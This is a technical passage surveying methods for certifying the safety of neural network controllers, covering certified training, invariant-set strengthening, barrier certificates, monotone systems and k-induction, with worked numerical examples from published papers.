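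Some networks learn to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem in every period to plan several steps ahead, then applies the first planned action. That action can change abruptly when the plan starts or stops touching one of its limits. Plans probably touch the limits on the state most often when the system is already close to them, so a network that copies MPC may also be steep there. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) estimates the largest slope of two such controllers. It was about 3.2 for a chemical reactor and 19.9 for a drone moving vertically, where a change of one unit in the state can change the thrust by almost 20 newtons. The paper gives one maximum per system, so we can't tell from these figures where the controllers are steepest.

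Designers sometimes add a layer that projects the network's output onto the set of allowed actions, and this layer can introduce kinks of its own. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) points out that the projection makes the controller continuous with limited slope, but no longer smooth. The kinks appear where the projection starts to change the action, which for a safety constraint tends to be near the limit.

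Optimal control theory explains why many learned controllers saturate, using only the extreme actions. If the reward depends only on the state and the action enters the plant's equations linearly, the quantity to maximise at each moment is linear in the action. The best action is then at one end of the allowed range, and it jumps to the other end when the slope changes sign. Engineers call this bang-bang control. A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds zero as a third choice, and a quadratic penalty generally leads to intermediate actions.

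In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) recorded the actions of trained controllers over 1,000 steps on simulated robots. The controllers could choose any action in the range but consistently used the extremes, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. On a task that penalised large actions, the controller swung a pole up with extreme actions and then balanced it with actions near zero. Penalties therefore reduce the effect, but Seyde and colleagues also found that they can hinder exploration during training.

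Saturation can make verification easier or harder. Where the controller brakes fully throughout a cell, its output is constant and the bounds on it can be exact. But if the switch from full acceleration to full braking runs through a cell at the edge of the safe set, a verifier that bounds the action separately from the state must allow full acceleration everywhere in that cell. The recorded trajectories do not show how often this happens.

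Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often a trajectory crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to another. They trained 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 neurons on four simulated robot tasks. Crossings per unit of distance grew mainly in proportion to the number of neurons, and depth had a small effect.

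Training increased the number of crossings by about 50% along trajectories of the finished controller on one representative task, so the untrained network already had about two thirds of them. A cell of fixed size therefore contains more switching neurons mainly because the network is larger. These counts come from states that the controller visits and are not evidence that switches concentrate at the limits, but a network of the same size probably has many there too.

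### Training with the verifier's bounds

Many methods train a controller on counterexamples, repeatedly searching for states that violate the condition and adjusting the weights to remove the violations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, argue that this removes the violations found by the search without making the verifier's bounds tight, so the final proof needs many splits.

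Their method trains on the bounds. It learns a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. For every state with V(x) < ρ, the next state must satisfy V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ > 0 and stay inside a given box. The region V < ρ is then inductive, with a margin from the factor 1 − κ.

The method cuts the box into cells and uses linear bounds to compute the largest possible violation on each one. These bounds are differentiable, so training can reduce them directly. After every pass through the data, the method halves the cells that still fail. For a planar quadrotor, the number of cells grew from 46,336 to 29 million, of which 95.6% passed. α,β-CROWN settled the rest by examining another 154 million cells.

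The table compares the method with the best earlier one, which used counterexamples. Each entry gives the earlier result, then the new one. The last column is the certified region's share of the box, calculated from the volumes Shi and colleagues report.

| System | State variables | Training time | Verification time | Share of the box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min → 1.7 min | 33 s → 1.8 s | 42% → 88% |
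| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min → 3.3 min | 39 s → 3.0 s | 51% → 58% |
| Pendulum, partial measurements | 4 | 7.3 min → 11.8 min | 94 s → 5.3 s | 27% → 52% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min → 1.5 h | 1.1 h → 49 s | 0.06% → 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, partial measurements | 8 | 7.5 min → 2.0 h | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 0.0007% → 0.11% |

For the six-dimensional quadrotor, training and verification together took longer than before (1.51 hours instead of 1.24), but the certified region was 16 times larger. The certified share of the box still drops sharply as the dimension grows, although some states in the box may be unrecoverable under any controller. The controllers are small, with eight neurons per hidden layer. Training has to reward a large region explicitly, because it could otherwise meet the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

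Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, also train through a verifier's bounds, but over many steps. They bound the reachable set of a simple vehicle step by step with CROWN, the linear-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, and add the volume of these sets to the training loss. Two controllers, one trained with a high weight on this term and one with a low weight, drove the vehicle almost identically, but the computed sets were much tighter for the high weight. Controllers with nearly the same behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

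Another term penalises changes in the computed box from one step to the next, starting at a chosen time. In one experiment the penalty began at step 22 of 40, and the computed set for step 23 fell inside the set for step 22, which certifies the step-22 set as inductive. That set is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal region is 1 unit on each side, so the proof guarantees that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside. Chaudhury and colleagues note that such penalties encourage inductiveness but do not guarantee it, so training can end without a proof.

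### Training for a chosen polytope

*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2026 version) starts from a set the designer chooses. It works in continuous time, so the proof only concerns the faces of the polytope. The method bounds the worst-case motion across each face and adds a penalty for every face where the bound does not guarantee inward motion by a small margin. Once all faces pass, the penalty is zero and training optimises only performance. Checking all the faces takes one vectorised computation, so the training loop can repeat it at every iteration.

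Polytopes with more faces than a box need extra coordinates. For a vehicle with position p and velocity v, the method adds p + v, the slanted coordinate that worked for the cart. The extra coordinates make the bounds looser, so the method also trains the matrix that converts the coordinates back to the original state.

One experiment used a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each of its parameters. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method, FI-ODE. The certified set was about 100 times smaller than FI-ODE's (0.00152 versus 0.158 in volume). The paper suggests this is because FI-ODE can reshape its set during training, while the polytope stays fixed.

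In another experiment, one network learned to control every vehicle in a platoon, with disturbances of up to 10% in each vehicle's acceleration. The time needed grew from 43 seconds for 4 vehicles (8 state variables) to 25 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). But the network was trained only for invariance, so the result does not show how well such a controller could do another task at the same time.

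### Making the network linear next to the limit

In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) remove the irregularity by using a network architecture that is exactly affine (linear plus a constant) throughout a buffer region next to the limit. Elsewhere the network can take any shape. The method applies when the controller influences the limited quantity only through that quantity's derivatives, as with the cart.

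For a limit y ≤ y_max, the buffer caps the speed towards the limit at β(y_max − y), which falls to zero at the limit. To slow the cart quickly enough, the controller has to keep the acceleration at or below −β times the velocity.

The proof only checks the corners of the buffer. Suppose the plant's response is within ε of a linear function throughout the buffer. The controller must meet the condition at each corner with 2ε to spare. The linear function then meets it with ε to spare at every corner, and therefore everywhere in the buffer, because a linear function is largest at a corner. The true response is within ε of the linear function, so it meets the condition too.

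No trajectory that enters the buffer below the speed limit can then cross y_max, as long as it stays within the buffer's other bounds. Bouvier and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum and a space shuttle landing. Their method does not need the plant's equations, but it estimates ε from samples, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is not too low. The controller must also use one linear rule throughout the buffer, even where a more varied one would perform better.

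### Copying a controller that has a margin

A network's margin can also come from a conventional controller. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) starts from the fact that a network cannot copy MPC perfectly. A largest error exists because both controllers have bounded outputs on a closed and bounded set, but a proof needs its numerical value.

Alsmeier and colleagues choose the permitted error ε first and design the MPC to tolerate it. They then choose enough training points to keep the network within ε. If the nearest training point to a state is at distance d, the error at that state is at most

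(L_MPC + L_NN)·d + ε_D,

where L_MPC and L_NN are the largest slopes of the two controllers and ε_D is the largest error on the training points. The distance must therefore be at most (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

For the reactor, which has four state variables, ε was 0.05, ε_D was 0.01 and the slopes were 3.15 and 3.5. Every state therefore had to be within 0.006 of a training point, which took 6.4 million points. Halving that distance would take about 16 times as many. The reactor's next state changes by at most 0.05 per unit of action, so an error of 0.05 in the action shifts the next state by at most 0.0025. The set of states from which the MPC can find a valid plan is inductive with a margin that covers this shift and a separate disturbance of 0.001.

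Alsmeier and colleagues then tested the network from 100 starting states, including states near the lowest and highest value of each variable in the set. Over 16,000 steps, the system never left the set or violated a constraint. The largest error was 0.00086, well below the permitted 0.05. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per action on average, and the MPC took 20.7 milliseconds. The proof assumes that the slopes and the set are correct, but the slope of the MPC comes from 10,000 sampled points and the set comes from a grid. The proof also requires every state to have a training point nearby on the same smooth piece of the MPC, which dense coverage alone does not ensure.

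Tolerating error also limits the controller's options. The MPC must plan with actions at least 0.05 inside their limits, which removes 20% of the reactor's action range. Only 31% of the grid points in the allowed box ended up in the certified set, although a controller without this tolerance would also lose some of them. For the drone, with ε = 3 newtons and a 30-step plan, the safety allowance grew with each predicted step, and by the last step it had narrowed the allowed altitude range by 31% and the velocity range by 37%.

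### Controllers that must stay as they are

All of these methods produce a new controller. If the plant or the safe set changes, the designer may have to train again and repeat any tests of the old network. Sometimes retraining is impossible, for example when a supplier provides only the finished network or when the approval covers only those weights. The verifier then has to work with whatever irregularities the network has.

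A fixed network's activation functions determine how precisely a verifier can describe it. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) describes networks by polynomial equations and inequalities. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 are exact. A saturation function also has an exact description, but the smooth function tanh does not. One simple approximation of tanh requires only that y lie between −1 and 1 and between 0 and z. At z = 2 the true output is 0.96, but this approximation allows any value from 0 to 1, so a proof must also cover a controller that barely acts. Adding inequalities tightens the description but doesn't make it exact. The paper offers replacement functions that resemble tanh and have exact descriptions,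 but using them means changing the network.

A governor can correct the commands of a fixed network. In the moving-mass simulations, *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* placed one between the learned controller and the plant. In each sampling period, the governor solves an optimisation problem and, if necessary, changes the command so that the mass slows down before it reaches the boundary. None of 500 simulations with random disturbances violated a constraint. The proof has to cover both the network and the governor, and the computer must solve the optimisation problem within every sampling period.

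## Strengthening the set until the one-step check passes

If S fails the one-step check under F itself and the controller can't be changed, the proof needs a smaller set that still contains X0 and that F maps into itself. Verification researchers call this replacement strengthening because membership in a smaller set is a stronger claim about the system's states.

### Why a stronger claim can be easier to prove

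Strengthening a claim can make its induction step easier to prove, because the step also assumes the claim. In Bradley's example with two integers, each step adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y. The condition y ≥ 1 fails the check because a step from x = −1 and y = 1 gives y = 0. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 excludes that state. Both conditions are then easy to prove, because x + 1 ≥ 0 if x ≥ 0, and y + x ≥ 1 if y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0.

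*Safety Verification of Discrete-Time Systems via Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and colleagues, 2024) defines an inductive strengthening of a safety property as the property combined with a further condition that makes the combination inductive. One can look for the whole combination at once, or prove extra facts one at a time and use each in later proofs. Both methods work for Bradley's example, since x ≥ 0 is inductive without assuming anything about y.

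The rotating example, F(x) = 0.9·R·x on the square S = [−1, 1]², needs two sets of conditions proved together: those defining S, and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.42 and |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1.42, which define a diamond. S is not inductive by itself. Neither is the diamond, because F maps it to a square of half-width 0.904, whose corners lie outside the diamond. But that smaller square lies inside S, and F maps S into the region |x₁ ± x₂| ≤ 1.273, which lies inside the diamond. The intersection of S and the diamond, an octagon, is therefore inductive, and the proof of each set's conditions uses the other's.

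### Deleting the states that leave

A mechanical way to find such conditions is to start from S and keep deleting the states that step out of what is left:

I₀ = S, Iⱼ₊₁ = Iⱼ ∩ F⁻¹(Iⱼ)

Here F⁻¹(Iⱼ) is the set of states whose next state lies in Iⱼ. After j rounds, Iⱼ contains exactly the states from which the system stays in S for at least j steps. One round is often not enough, as with the cart near its position limit.

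In the rotating example, the next state is 0.636·(x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂). It lies in the square if |x₁ ± x₂| ≤ 1/0.636 = 1.571, so the first round cuts off the four corners and leaves the octagon

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ ± x₂| ≤ 1.571.

In the second round, the next state must also satisfy the new conditions. The sum of its coordinates is 1.273·x₁ and their difference is −1.273·x₂, so the new conditions hold whenever |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1.23. This is already true everywhere in the octagon, so the second round removes nothing and the iteration stops. The octagon is therefore the largest inductive subset of S. It contains X0 = [−0.7, 0.7]², so the system is safe.

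Like most largest inductive sets, this octagon has no margin, so a verifier with any error at the edge would still reject it. Cutting the corners deeper creates a margin. With 1.42 in place of 1.571, the coordinates of the next state are at most 0.904, which is 0.096 below the limit of 1. Their sum and difference are at most 1.273, which is 0.147 below the limit of 1.42, or a distance of 0.104 in the plane. A verifier therefore accepts the smaller octagon if its computed set extends less than 0.096 beyond the true image.

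Any cut between 1.4 and 1.571 gives an inductive set that contains X0. A cut at √2 ≈ 1.414 makes the octagon regular and gives the largest margin, 0.1 on every side. With a cut below 1.4, the octagon no longer contains the corners of X0.

### When the exact iteration fails

Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, prove that the iteration converges to the largest invariant subset if S is closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous. Their systems can switch between finitely many modes, and a fixed controller is the case with one mode. In that case, if a state lies in every Iⱼ, its next state does too, so the limit is inductive. No round deletes a state from an inductive subset of S, so the limit contains every such subset.

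The sets may shrink until they no longer contain X0. Under the exact iteration, this proves that the system is unsafe, because a starting state deleted by round j leaves S within j steps. For the weak controller with F(x) = 1.01x on [−1, 1], the set after j rounds is [−1/1.01ʲ, 1/1.01ʲ]. Its half-width drops below 0.5 in round 70, and the trajectory from 0.5 leaves S at step 70.

The iteration may also go on forever. Take S = [−2, 2] and a ReLU loop with

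F(x) = 0.5x + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2/3) − 1.5·ReLU(−x − 2/3).

Near 0 this loop halves the state, but it pushes states of magnitude greater than 1 outward. After j rounds, the remaining set is the interval of half-width 1 + 1/2ʲ, so the sets approach [−1, 1] without reaching it. None of them is inductive, although there is an easy proof using the smaller interval [−0.9, 0.9], which F maps to [−0.8, 0.8].

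The cart shows the same behaviour with a linear controller. If S only limits the position, x ≤ 1, the first round adds the condition x + 0.1v ≤ 1, the second adds 0.99x + 0.18v ≤ 1, and every later round adds another linear condition. The condition from round 20 removes only states with x < −8 and v > 15. The iteration never stops, yet the parallelogram found earlier proves the cart safe with four inequalities. Li and Liu name only special cases in which the iteration is guaranteed to stop, such as finite state machines.

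### Deleting cells with computed bounds

A verifier can't compute F⁻¹(Iⱼ) exactly for a neural network loop, but it can run the iteration on cells:

1. Cut S into finitely many cells.
2. Compute F̂(C) for every remaining cell C.
3. Delete each cell whose F̂(C) does not lie inside the union of the remaining cells.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

The procedure always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one cell. Let U be the union of the cells that remain. Each state in U lies in some remaining cell C, and its next state lies in F(C) ⊆ F̂(C) ⊆ U. So F(U) ⊆ U, and if U also contains X0, the system is safe.

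On the ReLU loop above, with cells of width 0.25 and a verifier error of 0.01, three rounds of deletions shrink the interval from [−2, 2] to [−0.75, 0.75], and the next round deletes nothing. Because the grid is coarse, the iteration skips the troublesome limit set [−1, 1] and stops at a smaller set that passes the check with some margin.

Coarse cells can also make a proof fail. Suppose we cut the square of the rotating example into 16 cells of width 0.5, and let F̂(C) be the smallest box around the true image of C. The boxes for the four corner cells extend outside S, so the first round deletes these cells. The box for each of the other eight cells along the edge overlaps a corner cell, so the second round deletes them too. The third round deletes the four central cells, leaving the set empty.

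With 64 cells of width 0.25, the same collapse takes seven rounds. With 256 cells of width 0.125, the first round deletes ten cells at each corner and the second deletes none. The remaining 216 cells form a jagged octagon that contains X0 and covers 84% of the square, compared with 91% for the largest inductive set.

The computed bounds are as tight as boxes allow in all three cases, so the collapse comes from cell size alone. Deleting one cell spuriously removes a place where other cells could land, which leads to further deletions. Losing X0 therefore proves nothing here, unlike in the exact iteration.

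Li and Liu bound the loss in each round. If the smallest cells have width ε and F stretches distances by at most ρ, a round keeps every state that the exact round would keep if it started from the current set shrunk by ρε on all sides. These losses can add up over many rounds, so Li and Liu's guarantee of finding an invariant set from the inside requires the system to satisfy a robust version of invariance.

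Keeping the undecided cells as well gives an outer approximation without that requirement. The procedure stops after finitely many rounds, and the resulting set contains the largest invariant set and converges to it as ε goes to 0. Any state outside the approximation is therefore unsafe, but the approximation may not be invariant itself, so it cannot be used to prove that a state is safe.

#### Inner and outer sets for plants with a learned part

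*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (August 2026) applies both approximations to plants whose model contains a neural network. The control input is free, so the method keeps a cell if at least one action sends the cell's entire computed image into the remaining cells. If no action works, the method halves the cell and tries again, deleting a cell only when it has reached a minimum width. By the argument above, the surviving cells form a controlled invariant set for any minimum width, though that set may be empty.

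A second pass marks a cell as certainly lost if every action sends it out of the allowed region or into cells already marked lost. Cells in neither group stay undecided, and their total area shrinks as the grid gets finer.

In a lane-keeping example with two state variables, a small network replaces the equations for a car travelling at 6 metres per second. With steering limited to 5 degrees, computing the invariant set took 0.35 seconds at 32 cells per side and 3.81 seconds at 1,024. The second example uses a network with three layers of 256 neurons to model a point moving through a turbulent flow. Computing its invariant set took 80 seconds at 1,024 cells per side and 34 minutes at 4,096. A GPU computed the bounds in parallel.

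The method assumes that the state and action limits are boxes or finite unions of boxes, and that the known part of the plant is smooth. It does not account for disturbances, so its guarantee applies to the learned model and not to the physical car, whose motion differs slightly from the network's prediction. The resulting set is also only control invariant. To certify a fixed controller, one would have to replace the search over actions with bounds on the controller's output, as in the four steps above.

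### Barrier certificates

Instead of listing cells, one can describe the smaller set by a barrier certificate. For a discrete-time system, this is a function B that is at most 0 on X0, is positive on the unsafe states and satisfies B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. The last condition makes the set of states with B ≤ 0 inductive. In the rotating example, the unit disc corresponds to B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The trimmed octagon corresponds to B(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|, |x₁ + x₂|/1.42, |x₁ − x₂|/1.42) − 1, which a ReLU network can compute exactly.

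Searches usually fix a template, such as polynomials of a given degree, and look for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. Oumer and colleagues give a system with one state variable on which the simplest template, a linear B, fails. The state x lies between 0 and 3 and halves at each step. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The system is safe because the first step takes x past the unsafe interval to between 1 and 1.15. But a linear B that is at most 0 at x = 2 and positive at 1.9 must also be positive at 1, so it violates the third condition.

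Their remedy is to use several functions B₀, …, Bₖ with the same template. B₀ is at most 0 on X0, and every function is positive on the unsafe states. A step from the region Bᵢ ≤ 0 leads to the region Bᵢ₊₁ ≤ 0, and a step from the last region stays in it. Two linear functions are enough in the example, with B₀ = 1.95 − x covering the initial states and B₁ = x − 1.5 covering all later ones. Each condition still concerns a single step, whereas k-induction certificates assume several safe steps in a row.

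### Training a certificate from counterexamples

B can itself be a neural network. The usual training loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, resembles the one that Giacobbe and colleagues use for hardware designs. A verifier searches for a state that violates one of the three conditions, and the learner retrains B on data that now includes that state and some of its neighbours. Once the verifier proves that no such state exists, B is a barrier certificate. A counterexample rules out only the current B and may reveal nothing about whether the system is safe. The loop is not guaranteed to end, since each repair can create violations elsewhere. If the controller may change as well, the learner can repair either network.

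#### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used the loop for a spacecraft docking with another in two dimensions. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre between the two craft. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced controllers that nearly always docked but did not reliably keep to the speed limit. In 4,000 simulations each, a controller with two layers of 64 neurons always kept to the limit, one with layers of 200 did so 92% of the time, and one with layers of 32 only 5%.

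The certificate V must prove that the spacecraft reaches the docking region as well as that it stays safe. V is at most β on the starting states and at least α > β on the unsafe states. It must fall by at least a fixed ε at each step from any state outside the docking region where V ≤ β. Because V has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must reach the docking region without entering an unsafe state. The proof does not cover what happens after arrival.

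Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate V together, using the verifier Marabou to find counterexamples. The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate had two layers of 30. With a 12-hour limit per run, the plain method succeeded once in 25 runs, on the smallest starting region, a square extending 1 metre from the target in each direction. They then hard-coded V on the docking region and on the unsafe states, so that the network had to learn it only on the states in between. With this change, the largest starting region that could be verified extended 3 metres from the target, and two of five runs succeeded at that size.

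To extend the range, they trained a sequence of controllers. The first docks from nearby. Each later one starts farther out and only has to steer the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers. Five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction. The sequence took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage.

Mandal and colleagues relied on several favourable conditions. The plant's one-step equations are linear, its state has four variables, and linear inequalities describe the docking region and approximate the speed limit. Most importantly, they could change the controller, whereas the competition tools that failed on a similar docking task had to verify a fixed one.

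The required decrease of V is only 10⁻⁷ per step, smaller than the usual tolerance of floating-point solvers. Training used a target decrease of 10⁻⁴, so the actual slack is probably larger, but the verified condition alone gives little protection against rounding.

#### Finding the valid part of a trained barrier

A trained B often satisfies the conditions in one region and violates them in another. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) keep B unchanged and look for a region where it is valid.

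Their method first cuts S into boxes and uses linear bounds to find those where B(F(x)) ≤ 0 certainly holds. It then looks for a connected piece of the set B ≤ 0 that lies within these boxes. This piece may still not be inductive, because a discrete-time system can jump from it to another piece of B ≤ 0, possibly outside S, just as Oumer and colleagues' example jumps over its unsafe interval. The method therefore bounds how far one step can reach and checks that B is positive everywhere else within that distance of the piece.

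A ReLU network with one hidden layer is linear on each region between the lines (or planes) where its neurons switch, so the method traces the piece region by region. It starts in one region and moves to neighbouring regions through the faces where B is negative, until it has visited them all. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a B with 20 neurons, the bounding took 1.2 seconds and the tracing 8.3 seconds. For a bicycle with three state variables and a B with 10 neurons, the bounding took 9.5 seconds and the tracing 8.8 seconds.

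The method requires B to have a single hidden layer and F to be a ReLU network. In both tests, Vaisi and colleagues fitted a network to 2,000 samples of the plant's equations and then trained a controller with five neurons. The certified sets are therefore inductive for the fitted model, and a proof about the plant would also need a bound on the fitting error. Tracing time grows like Nⁿ for N neurons and n state variables, so doubling the neurons quadruples it in two dimensions. If no piece passes, the method returns no set and doesn't repair B.

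#### Growing a set that is already inductive

Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, start from a small inductive set that attracts nearby trajectories even under disturbances, and work outward instead of deleting states from S. They train a network to approximate a function whose level sets describe all states that reach this small set without leaving S. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN then certifies one of the network's level sets. This suits controllers that hold a system near a resting point, but someone has to supply the small set first and show that it attracts nearby trajectories.

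### Monotone systems with thousands of states

Every method so far slows down sharply as the number of state variables grows, but monotone systems have a structure that avoids this. A system is monotone if raising any state variable never lowers any variable of the next state. In symbols, x ≤ y implies F(x) ≤ F(y), where ≤ applies coordinate by coordinate. Traffic networks are an example, since more cars on one road section now never mean fewer cars on another section later.

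For a monotone system, one evaluation of F can show that a box is inductive, in any dimension. If F(z) ≤ z, then every state x ≤ z has F(x) ≤ F(z) ≤ z, so the set of states x ≤ z is inductive.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) builds on this idea. It assumes that the unsafe set is upper-closed, which means that any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. For example, the states that exceed a limit on traffic density form an upper-closed set. The paper proves that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate B. The proof uses the set of all states that lie below some reachable state. F maps this set into itself because F preserves the order. If the system is safe, the set contains no unsafe state, because a reachable state above it would be unsafe too.

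With a monotone B, the verifier only has to check two corners of each cell. Let a be the lowest corner, b the highest, and δ the threshold of the certified set B ≤ δ. The check is

if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(F(b)) ≤ δ.

Checking that B(F(b)) ≤ δ whenever B(a) ≤ δ covers the whole cell, because B and F both preserve the order. If some x in the cell has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(a) ≤ B(x) ≤ δ, so the check gives B(F(b)) ≤ δ, and therefore B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(b)) ≤ δ. A simulator can supply F(b), so the method doesn't need the plant's equations. Alavi and colleagues train a network that is monotone by construction, with a loss that adds up the violations at the corners. When the loss reaches zero, every check holds, so no separate proof is needed. Otherwise, they refine the cells and train again.

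The largest test was a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators with the connections of a power grid. The method trained a controller and a certificate for it in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator evaluations. A grid that only halved each variable's range would have 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ cells. The two general-purpose methods that Alavi and colleagues compared it with failed on this network, but neither uses monotonicity.

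However, that certificate assumes two safe steps in a row, and the one for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables assumes 50,000 safe steps in a row. An ordinary one-step certificate was much harder to get. For a traffic example with only two state variables, the one-step check failed with the original four cells and passed only after refinement to 103,000 cells.

The structural assumption also excludes many control loops. In the rotating example, raising x₂ lowers the first coordinate of the next state, so the loop is not monotone. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a monotone one with more variables. The usual embedding replaces each variable with a lower and an upper limit, which encloses the state in a box at every step. In the rotating example, the box's half-width grows by 27% per step, from 0.7 to 0.89 and then to 1.13. The embedded system leaves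 S on its second step, although the original system never does.

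## How k-induction works and when over-approximation defeats it

Whereas strengthening replaces the safe set S with a smaller one, k-induction keeps S and changes the induction rule so that the proof may assume several consecutive safe states. The certificates for the oscillator network and the 1,000-variable traffic network already relied on k-induction.

### The rule

Write Fʲ for j applications of F, and choose a whole number k ≥ 1. The rule has two conditions:

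1. Base case: if x is in X0, then x, F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) all lie in S.
2. Step: if x, F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) all lie in S, then Fᵏ(x) lies in S too.

If both hold, every trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … that starts in X0 stays in S forever. The base case shows that x₀ to xₖ₋₁ are in S. If k consecutive states xₜ to xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ are in S, the step, applied to x = xₜ, shows that xₜ₊ₖ is in S as well. The k states from xₜ₊₁ to xₜ₊ₖ are then all in S, so the step applies again at xₜ₊₁, and so on for every later state.

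For k = 1 this is the ordinary one-step rule with S as the candidate set. A larger k makes the step easier to prove, because it assumes more, but makes the base case harder, because it covers more states. The base case is a reachability analysis over k − 1 steps, so it can also find bugs. For the weak controller with F(x) = 1.01x, the base case fails at k = 71 because the trajectory from 0.5 leaves S at step 70.

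K-induction comes from hardware verification. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe it for circuits, whose states are finite strings of bits. Sheeran, in *SAT-based verification*, recalls that Stålmarck invented it during a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs about circuits. Depth in the 2000 paper starts at zero, so "induction with depth 0" is ordinary induction and depth 2 means k = 3.

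Circuits that delay their signals needed greater depths. Sheeran and her co-authors compared two designs of an 11-bit counter and proved that their outputs always agree. With one extra delay stage at the output, the proof needed depth 2 and took 46 seconds. With two stages it needed depth 6 and took 283 seconds, and with three it needed depth 10 and took 526 seconds.

Current solvers still use k-induction. *Golem* describes one that searches for a path of length n from the initial states to an error, increases n step by step, and also tests whether the safety property is k-inductive. Control researchers have applied k-induction to barrier certificates as well. Anand and colleagues did this for random systems, and *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) does it for neural certificates, which the next section covers.

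### Strengthening without writing down the set

Let Sₖ be the set of states from which the system stays in S for k consecutive states:

Sₖ = {x : x, F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) ∈ S}

The step condition holds exactly when F maps Sₖ into itself.

- Suppose that the step holds and x is in Sₖ. Then F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) lie in S by the definition of Sₖ, and Fᵏ(x) lies in S by the step. These are k consecutive safe states starting from F(x), so F(x) is in Sₖ.
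- Suppose that F maps Sₖ into itself and x is in Sₖ. Then F(x) is in Sₖ, so the k-th state counted from F(x), which is Fᵏ(x), lies in S.

The base case is X0 ⊆ Sₖ, and Sₖ ⊆ S by definition. A k-induction proof for S is therefore an ordinary induction proof for the smaller set Sₖ, but it does not require a description of Sₖ.

Sₖ is also the set that remains after k − 1 rounds of deleting the states that leave the current set in one step. So the inductive step holds at k exactly when round k deletes nothing. If it holds at k, it also holds at every larger value.

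The trajectories that leave S determine which k works. An exit run is the sequence of consecutive safe states just before a trajectory leaves S. If an exit run has k or more states, its last k states are safe and the next state is unsafe, which violates the step. So S satisfies the step exactly when every exit run is shorter than k.

The cart shows how inertia lengthens exit runs. The controller is still u = −x − 2v, but the specification now limits both position and speed, so S is the square |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1. A cart at x = 0.73 with v = 1 brakes too late and passes through six safe states, counting the first, before reaching x = 1.0009. No exit run in this square is longer, so the inductive step holds at k = 7 and fails at k = 6. The base case holds because a cart that starts at rest between −0.5 and 0.5 never leaves the square.

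The set S₇ takes 16 linear inequalities to write out, compared with four for the square. *Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction* (2015) explains that the inductive invariant corresponding to a k-inductive property is often much more complex than the property itself, and that k-induction allows the simpler property in exchange for a more complex check. A simple inductive set may still exist, but someone has to find it. Here, one such set is the parallelogram |x| ≤ 0.5, |x + v| ≤ 0.5, which contains the starting states, lies in S, and needs only four inequalities.

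If S limits only the position, x ≤ 1, then k-induction fails for every k. A cart can start far enough to the left to stay in S for k steps and still move fast enough to cross the limit on the next step.

### Two steps of the rotating example

The square S = [−1, 1]² fails the one-step check for F(x) = 0.9·R·x because the corners step out. Two steps make two eighth-turns, which is a quarter turn:

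F²(x₁, x₂) = 0.81·(−x₂, x₁)

A quarter turn maps the square S onto itself, and the factor 0.81 shrinks it. So F² maps S to [−0.81, 0.81]², and the induction step holds at k = 2.

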